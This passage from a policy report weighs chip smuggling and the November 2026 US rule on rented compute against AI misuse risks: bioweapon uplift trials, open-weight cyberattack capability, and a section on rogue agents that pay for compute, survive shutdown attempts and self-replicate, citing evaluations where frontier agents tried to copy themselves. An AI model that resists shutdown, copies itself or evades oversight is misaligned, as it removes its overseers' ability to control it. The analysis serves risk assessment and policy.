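One Chinese dealer described to reporters a single order of 2,000 chips, which would be enough for every task in the table except the last. The training compute of leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Two years of growth at that rate from Evo 2, released in early 2025, would raise the requirement to between 3,000 and 11,000 H100s. That would be too many for most of the small buyers reporters have found, but still under 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

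Many such models are public, so few people would need to train one themselves. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that attack bacteria. GovAI found that AI coding agents make it easier to get around the safeguards in biological models, but judged that the risk of Evo 2 being misused is most likely low, even after fine-tuning.

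### What the evidence on biological weapons shows

The risk of biological weapons depends little on the number of chips, because a model only gives advice and somebody still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of how much that advice helps beginners.

The trial's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus, using harmless materials. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. In that respect, their access resembled using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

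Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

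The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

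Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. Many people had taken the result as a sign that hands-on skill is the real barrier. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for one of the tasks, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%.

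The 41% may overstate how well beginners can do, since the people who picked the right plan could also have been more careful workers. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and think a new trial could show a larger benefit. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with 2026 models.

Models have outscored experts on written tests for some time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, said in December 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems. On one test of such problems in virology, three dozen experts averaged 22% and the latest models scored 55 to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Beginners helped by AI scored only 28%, according to the same article. They apparently got little of the models' knowledge,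 which fits the laboratory results.

The newest models have improved only slightly on this test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the model OpenAI released in November 2026, found that the model scored about 61% with its biological classifiers switched off, three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio saw no large jump in biology capabilities overall.

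Actual misuse is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed five cases in September 2026 in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, but said it could not assert that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A more permissive model can undo a closed model's safeguards. In one case, described by Singh (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, a platform sent the requests Claude rejected to models with looser rules.

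Open-weight models can fill that role, and users can run them without any company noticing. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model of June 2026, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models in tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. RAND found the biological capabilities of open-weight models quite comparable to those of frontier models.

Researchers at RAND have reached different conclusions about how much AI models add to the risk of biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She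 describes getting information from a model as one small step, to be followed by obtaining materials, building and testing a biological agent, and releasing it.

The trial counts against Brent and McKelvey's claim for beginners. It is much weaker evidence about trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have a laboratory. A model's help could matter more to them, and they would not need many chips to get it.

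### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a capable model can do most of the work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the best measure of what people can do with downloaded models.

AISI tested the models on 70 short, single-skill tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the largest network it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models therefore trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

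AISI notes that it did not try to get the most out of the open models, so they may look slightly weaker than they are. It warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would have matched them between August and November. In July, Kimi K3 was still well short of them.

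The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3 completed the largest network in one of ten attempts. From this, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A bank or a power company should be a much harder target.

Each attempt takes little money or computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for an attack on a network, and estimates that this many would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. Running K3 takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so 100 million tokens require about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could perform that in about an hour at 40% utilisation. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but even at 4% utilisation it would take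 about nine hours.

An attacker who owned those 16 chips could make hundreds of attempts a year, and no cloud company could see or stop them. Most people wouldn't need the chips, since many companies now host K3 and charge by the token. But those companies can watch for misuse and close accounts, so a careful attacker has a reason to prefer a private machine.

Defenders use the same models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the company turned to open-weight models to investigate because closed models' safeguards mistook the work for an attack and blocked it. The article also reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.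 That seems right, but a better model protects a hospital with old software only if someone uses it to fix the hospital's systems before an attacker gets there.

### Agents that run and pay for themselves

A rogue agent would need a copy of its own parameters, computers to run them on, and a way to keep those computers available after people try to shut it down. If it rented the computers, it would also need money. The basic condition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) is that income must cover the cost of running the model, computing, storage and transaction fees, and leave a reserve for bad weeks. The agent would also depend on suppliers that accept digital payments.

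How hard that condition is to meet depends on the size of the model. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the 16 chips needed to run one copy of K3 would cost about $420,000 a year. A model that fits on a single chip would cost about $26,000 a year, but would probably be worse at earning money. No public test seems to have shown an agent supporting itself this way for long while people tried to stop it.

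Researchers have tested whether AI agents can spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A language model small enough to run on one GPU made the worm's decisions. In an isolated test network, the worm found weaknesses in other machines, broke into them and started new copies there. Individual attempts often failed, but the running copies kept trying other machines until an attempt succeeded.

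People started that worm deliberately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes such releases from cases where agents replicate on their own initiative. It reports successful replication under controlled conditions. According to the paper, people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents, and frontier agents have already tried to copy themselves in controlled evaluations. Agents can survive more easily on a test network than on the internet, where administrators remove intruders.

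To survive for long, an agent probably needs skills that models are still acquiring. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes, and put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks lasting weeks. That comparison is out of date, because the length of task that agents can manage has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could manage tasks of 40 working hours by around January 2027, about 17 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Open-weight models would follow some months later. A 50% success rate may be too low for an agent that has to avoid fatal mistakes, although the worm shows that having many copies can make up for much unreliability.

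Controls on chips bound for China hardly affect the danger from self-sustaining AI agents. A rogue agent could rent or break into computers in any country, and most of those computers would contain legally obtained chips. Sixteen chips are less than a millionth of the world's AI compute, so keeping that many from an agent would require owners and cloud companies everywhere to know what their machines were doing.

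### From leaked chips to published weights

Leaked compute can still contribute to all three dangers indirectly. A developer could use leaked chips to train a strong model and publish its parameters (weights). People who never had access to leaked chips could then run the model, and seizing the chips would not stop them.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot reportedly trained partly on restricted Blackwell chips, may be an example. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, and other companies now have copies on their servers. AISI points out that once weights are public, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

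K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, which people could already download, though it was well short of the best American models. Only this limited improvement over earlier open models can be blamed on K3's chips.

Leaked chips can make it possible for a developer to train and publish a dangerous model, but publishing is a separate decision from training. Moonshot could have kept K3 closed and sold access to it, as American companies do with their best models. A developer with a more dangerous model might well keep it closed, either by choice or because the Chinese government told it to.

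Moonshot could probably have trained K3 without leaked computing power. If it used about 30 trillion tokens, the main stage of training would have taken roughly 6,000 H100s for 90 days. Chinese companies had legally bought H800s with the combined speed of about 116,000 H100s. Even if experiments and unreleased models multiplied Moonshot's needs tenfold, as they seem to have done at OpenAI in 2024, it would have needed around 60,000 H100s for 90 days.

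That calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have taken a lot of computing power. Those H800s were also three years old, belonged to many companies and were busy with other work. A researcher at a large Chinese company said that training frontier models on Chinese chips is difficult or impossible, according to Tom's Hardware. Without leaked chips, Moonshot would have had to compete with everyone else in China for a much smaller supply of good ones. But the more K3's strength came from copying American models, the less it depended on leaked chips.

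The more likely effect of the leaks is that a model like K3 arrived earlier. In the estimate for the race, smuggling and foreign rentals together put Chinese developers about three to five months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If that also holds for cyberattacks, closing both leaks would have made the open-weight lag somewhere between seven and twelve months, instead of four to seven. Defenders would have had nearly twice as long to repair their systems before comparable abilities became free to download. The estimate is rough, and applying it to cyberattacks adds uncertainty, but the earlier arrival of such models is probably the largest effect that leaked chips have on these dangers.

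Developers in other countries limit that effect. OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and American chip controls don't stop an American company from publishing a stronger one. As long as open models from other countries are close behind China's, slowing Chinese developers affects who publishes a capability first more than when people can download it.

### Where scale still matters

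A few chips are enough to start an attack, but some harms grow with the number of AI agents running. An attacker who wanted to break into thousands of companies in a week, before they could fix a newly discovered flaw, would need many agents at once. So would someone trying to defraud millions of people.

Running many agents takes fewer chips than one might expect, because one copy of a model can serve many agents at once. LMSYS reports a peak of 2,633 tokens a second per GPU for K3 on Nvidia's newest hardware. If each agent needed 50 tokens a second, 64 such GPUs could support about 3,400 agents. A million agents would need about 19,000 GPUs, or nearly 50,000 H100e. These figures assume ideal conditions, and agents with long histories to read would need more GPUs.

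A million agents would therefore need a cluster more than half the size of the one planned for ByteDance in Malaysia. Criminals could not easily assemble a cluster that large, but a government or a large company could, so controls on big clusters still make sense against attacks on that scale. Those controls do much less against a few thousand agents, which one mid-sized smuggling order could support. A biological attack might not need many agents, since the harm would come from a pathogen that spreads by itself.

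Controls on training also limit how capable the models available for misuse are. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its "High" risk level for biology. Someone with a few chips could remove a model's safeguards but apparently could not turn a weaker model into a frontier one.

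That protection lasts only until someone publishes a stronger model. Ten months after OpenAI's test, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, and run it on a machine too small to be detected through any chip control.

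## Whether the leaks can be closed

No chip control can detect sixteen chips in a back office. A cluster of tens of thousands is easier to control, because it needs a large building and its owner usually wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. In November 2026 the US government began to use owners' dependence on future chips to restrict rented clusters. If its new rule works, Chinese companies will lose most of the compute they rent abroad, and some will probably turn to smugglers.

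### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, and by their foreign subsidiaries. BIS decides on applications case by case.

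According to National Law Review, suppliers have to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a supplier also needs a licence if an intermediary uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

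These duties continue after delivery. An operator that later starts serving a large Chinese customer needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

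National Law Review translates the 12 million TPP limit into 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. It takes fewer B300s than B200s to reach the limit because the B300's 4-bit mode raises its TPP, though the two chips are about equally fast at 8 bits. By these conversions, every reported deal of known size is far above the limit.

| Customer and provider | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
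| ByteDance with Oracle, as forecast | 250,000 B300-equivalents | about 1,100 |
| ByteDance with Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 108 |
| Tencent with a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200 | 45 |
| ByteDance in Indonesia, under consideration | 7,000 B200 | 21 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 7 |

WilmerHale finds no exception in this part of the rule for data centres that American companies run, so Oracle's cluster is not exempt. BIS could still license the Johor arrangement, since the administration has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China itself.

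Chips that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, need no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could benefit a good deal, since it uses such systems to choose videos for TikTok's users. The definition excludes systems that generate new content, so it wouldn't cover the video generation for which ByteDance wants part of the Aolani cluster. But a customer could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. A provider would notice the change only by checking what its customer runs, which providers generally say they don't do.

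Another part of the rule targets smuggling. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. BIS can therefore examine a buyer such as Company-1, the Southeast Asian firm in the Supermicro case, before the servers ship rather than years later.

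Smugglers could respond by moving to a country that is not on the list, such as India, where C4ADS has already traced shipments on their way to China. BIS can add countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, but it would be reacting to routes that smugglers had already used. Smugglers could also buy through an American company. The exemption for American recipients requires the supplier to file monthly reports naming the parties, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review (2026). But an American address proves little, since Alan Hao Hsu bought chips through Hao Global, an inactive Texas company.

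### What fits under the limit

By the formula in the first section, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is about 1/200 of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, but more than half of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. A customer that kept the chips for a year could get 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from them. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, and it is less than half of the yearly allowance for small orders under the old Diffusion Rule.

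How much compute Chinese companies could rent from a data centre without a licence depends on whether BIS applies its limit to each company or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to what a data centre provides to one Chinese company. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests a combined total. Without a licence, 100 Chinese customers could share a site with 75,000 H100s if each has its own limit, but only about 750 if BIS adds their use together. The combined total seems closer to the purpose of the rule, and BIS could settle the question in the final version. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) urges companies to comment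 on this question.

A customer can also spread its rentals across several providers. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including over digital links. But ten unconnected providers would each have their own limit.

| Unconnected sites, each at the limit | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Roughly enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | over half of DeepSeek-R1's training |
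| 9 | 6,800 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Kimi K3's main stage of training, at 30 trillion tokens |
| 215 | 163,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4's training |
| 1,300 | 1 million | 3 × 10²⁷ | replacing everything Chinese companies rent |

A customer could plausibly rent from nine separate data centres, though not from 1,300 and probably not from 215. Each site would have about 60 terabytes of memory, enough for its own copy of a model the size of K3. The sites could exchange updates every few hours, which would slow the training somewhat. Exchanging updates would also make the sites "linked" and put them well over the limit, but each provider would see only a customer with 750 chips, and the customer might be the only one who knew about all nine sites. Experiments don't need to share a workload, so spreading the chips for them across sites looks lawful.

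Lowering the limit would not fix this, because customers could rent from more sites. BIS would need to know how much each Chinese company rents in total, so providers would have to report their customers' usage below the limit too. Providers already have these numbers in their billing records. The know-your-customer rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 could have been a start.

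A larger gap is inside the United States, which has more American chips than any other country. The rule was written to stop Chinese companies from renting these chips, but National Law Review points out that it covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported. The rule's text would therefore let a Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor rent one in Texas. American agencies could watch it more easily there, which may be enough to deter most customers.

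### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity was none of these. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access but has not become law. WilmerHale notes that this support suggests BIS thought it needed a new law.

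BIS's legal position is strongest for new shipments. Sending chips to Malaysia is an export, and export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. The position is weaker for chips already abroad. If an operator in Johor replaces a Japanese tenant with a Chinese one, no chip moves, but BIS still calls the change an in-country transfer. That reading has some support, because BIS's regulations define such a transfer as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country.

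The 90-day requirement for existing services looks weakest. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. The only stated penalty is the threat of future export restrictions. That may be enough, because a cloud provider that can't buy Nvidia's next chips will soon have little to sell. For the same reason, few providers will want to challenge BIS in court. A challenge would also be hard, because the 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual judicial review.

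The critics have a stronger case against BIS's claim that some large rentals have needed a licence since October 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Companies that followed BIS's published advice have reason to feel cheated. BIS also depends on suppliers to follow its guidance and volunteer what they know, and they have less reason to do either if the guidance can change meaning three years later.

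Other complaints concern the burden on lawful business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that a data centre's existing contracts may not entitle it to the information it now has to collect about its customers' customers. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under a separate part of the rule that covers chip factories, and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. These burdens are real but seem modest next to the amount of compute at stake, and BIS could reduce many of them in the final version.

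### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question of authority, but it seems more likely to pass anti-smuggling measures first. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence package. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, who said the bills had changed very little and Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

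| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | make chipmakers track where advanced chips are and report suspected diversion | cleared for the defence package |
| AI Overwatch Act | give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules | cleared for the defence package |
| Match Act | press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | cleared for the defence package |
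| Remote Access Security Act | give the Commerce Department authority over rented compute | passed by the House in January 2026, not law |

The descriptions of the bills come from The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority. That bill is not among the three that Eastland lists, and unless Congress adds it, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The limit on rentals would then still depend on an agency rule that the next administration could withdraw.

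The AI Overwatch Act might help, because it could make it harder for a president to relax chip controls. It would also affect licensed sales to China, which could give China more compute than either smuggling or remote cloud access.

The package could still fail before the president signs it. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. Nvidia is in a weaker position now. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes members of both parties demanding stricter chip controls. The Democrats, who take over both houses in January, have promised investigations.

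### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would allow three ways to verify a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspectors could visit the site, the company could attest to the location, or the chip could answer a signal. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly got around versions of the first two by showing inspectors dummy servers and supplying false records about the end user.

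The third method is harder to cheat. In a typical design, a computer at a known place, say Singapore, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away by fibre. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

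A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it look closer. Forwarding the signal from Singapore to a hidden chip in China would only add time. The scheme fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine in Singapore could then respond in its place. The difficulty of extracting the key depends on the chip's design.

A quick answer is therefore good evidence that a chip is still in the region, though it can't show which building the chip is in. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because a busy network can also cause delays. No answer is the hardest to interpret, because the chip may have gone to China, but it may also be broken, switched off or on a network that the operator has cut off from the internet for security. If 1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre were silent at any time, that would be 1,000 chips, several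 times a typical Chinese dealer's order, and someone would have to visit the data centre to check whether they were still there.

Location checks don't prevent renting. A B200 that ByteDance rents in Johor is where Nvidia's customer said it would be, so it would pass every check. The checks also come too late for chips already in China, whose owners won't install new software that reports them. They would become more useful as new chips replaced old ones. With the world's compute growing 2.6-fold a year, chips less than two years old would make up about 85% of it. If all new chips had to respond to location checks, smugglers would soon be limited to a shrinking supply of old chips and any others they could take offline without anyone following up.

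Nvidia's position on tracking has changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. At the end of November, days before Huang's appearance in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, which makes Foster's account easier to believe. Nvidia chooses which providers to include, so this commitment is much weaker than a law that covers every chip.

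### Who would enforce the rules

All of this creates work for a small agency. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 to control every kind of sensitive export. The servers that Company-1 bought in the Supermicro case cost 13 times that amount. When Grunewald and Fist made their smuggling estimate at CNAS, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

BIS now has to judge licence applications for five more countries, read monthly reports on American recipients and check claims about recommender systems. If the Chip Security Act passed, it would also have to follow up on chips that failed to report. Its record suggests it would be slow. It began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist the company until November 2026.

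BIS may be less eager to enforce a rule that came from elsewhere in the government. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government about issuing it. But those two bodies are more powerful than BIS and could make sure it gets the money for enforcement.

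The rule makes up for some of this by moving work to private companies. BIS doesn't have to find ByteDance's clusters if Nvidia and the server makers fear punishment for supplying them. Banks also have a reason to ask questions, because a data centre's owner may not repay its loans if the main tenant leaves. This should work well against a few large clusters with lenders and famous customers, but it will work much less well against dealers who buy through shell companies and are already breaking the law.

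### From renting to smuggling

Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips will look for others. Grunewald expects limits on cloud access to encourage more smuggling. A surge in smuggling worth more than $1 billion followed an earlier restriction, on the H20 chip, in April 2025.

However, that surge was small compared with the compute that companies rent. At $70,000 to $100,000 a chip, $1 billion buys 10,000 to 14,000 B200s, or roughly 25,000 to 36,000 H100e. The Financial Times surely missed some sales, but even several times as many chips would replace only a small part of a million rented H100e.

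Suppose Chinese companies rent 1 million H100e abroad, lose access to all of it, and replace some of it with smuggled chips. The last column adds those chips to Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025.

| Share replaced | Rented compute lost | Smuggled compute gained | Net change | Total smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0 | −1,000,000 | 660,000 |
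| A tenth | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | −900,000 | 760,000 |
| A quarter | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | −750,000 | 910,000 |
| Half | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | −500,000 | 1,160,000 |

Chinese developers end up with less compute in every row. Substitution would cancel out the rule only if smugglers replaced all of the rented chips, and they would struggle to replace even half. Epoch AI estimates that they moved about 40,000 H100e a month in 2025. At that pace, replacing a tenth of the rented chips would take two and a half months of smuggling beyond what they already do, and replacing half, or 500,000 H100e, would take more than a year. That half is equivalent to 200,000 B200s, which would cost about $21 billion at one and a half times the price Aolani's supplier charges.

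Some customers also have little use for smuggled chips. ByteDance, for example, wants part of its Malaysian capacity to serve users outside China. A large company with business abroad also risks more by dealing with smugglers than a start-up does, though it could rent from a Chinese cloud provider that had bought smuggled chips. In the first year, smuggled chips seem more likely to replace a tenth to a quarter of the lost capacity than half.

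But the compute that remains is harder to take away. Before the change, the US government could put pressure on the owners of 1 million of the 1.66 million leaked H100e. Afterwards, all of the leaked compute would be inside China. In the middle case, Chinese companies lose 750,000 H100e in all, but the amount beyond the US government's reach grows by 250,000, or 38%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the controls are for. If they are meant to slow Chinese developers down during a race, the loss of 750,000 H100e matters far more than where the rest is kept. But the trade could be a bad one for anyone preparing an international halt, because inspectors could find rented clusters in Malaysia through their owners, whereas an extra 250,000 smuggled H100e would exceed the hidden stock of 200,000 considered in the section on a halt.

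BIS could avoid some of this by licensing large rentals on conditions instead of refusing them. For example, a provider might have to report any large training run and keep the ability to stop it. Chinese companies would then have less reason to smuggle chips, and the United States would learn more about what they were training. But the companies would keep access to much of the compute. BIS could issue such licences under case-by-case review, but it has not said that it plans to.

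Besides smuggling chips, Chinese companies could replace lost cloud access by importing the H200s that Washington has approved, if Beijing allowed it, though Nvidia says it has stopped selling them. Huawei has too little memory to make enough chips to fill the gap. Data centres that lost a Chinese tenant and had debts to pay could become a source of smuggled chips. Selling the chips to China would require a licence that the owners would not get, but smugglers already operate without licences. Most owners could probably find another tenant, though, because chips are so scarce.

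### The first weeks

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for less than three weeks, and no Chinese developer seems to have said publicly that it had lost a cluster. The clearest effect was that Chinese companies hurried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule began. Those reservations alone will not protect them, because the limit also applies to existing services.

The 90-day transition period may matter more, because it is about as long as a large training run. A 90,000-H100e cluster of the kind Aolani planned could perform nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the 17 February deadline, roughly twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Claude Opus 4. The customer could also copy the finished model home by then. Companies with rented clusters therefore have good reason to use them for training now and leave serving users for later.

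Moonshot, which was already short of chips, may be among the first companies affected by the rule. It has reportedly used GB300s in Thailand, one of the five countries where new shipments now need a licence. A company of ByteDance's size can spread its work over chips in several countries while it waits for BIS to decide. Moonshot has fewer alternatives, one of which is the grey market.
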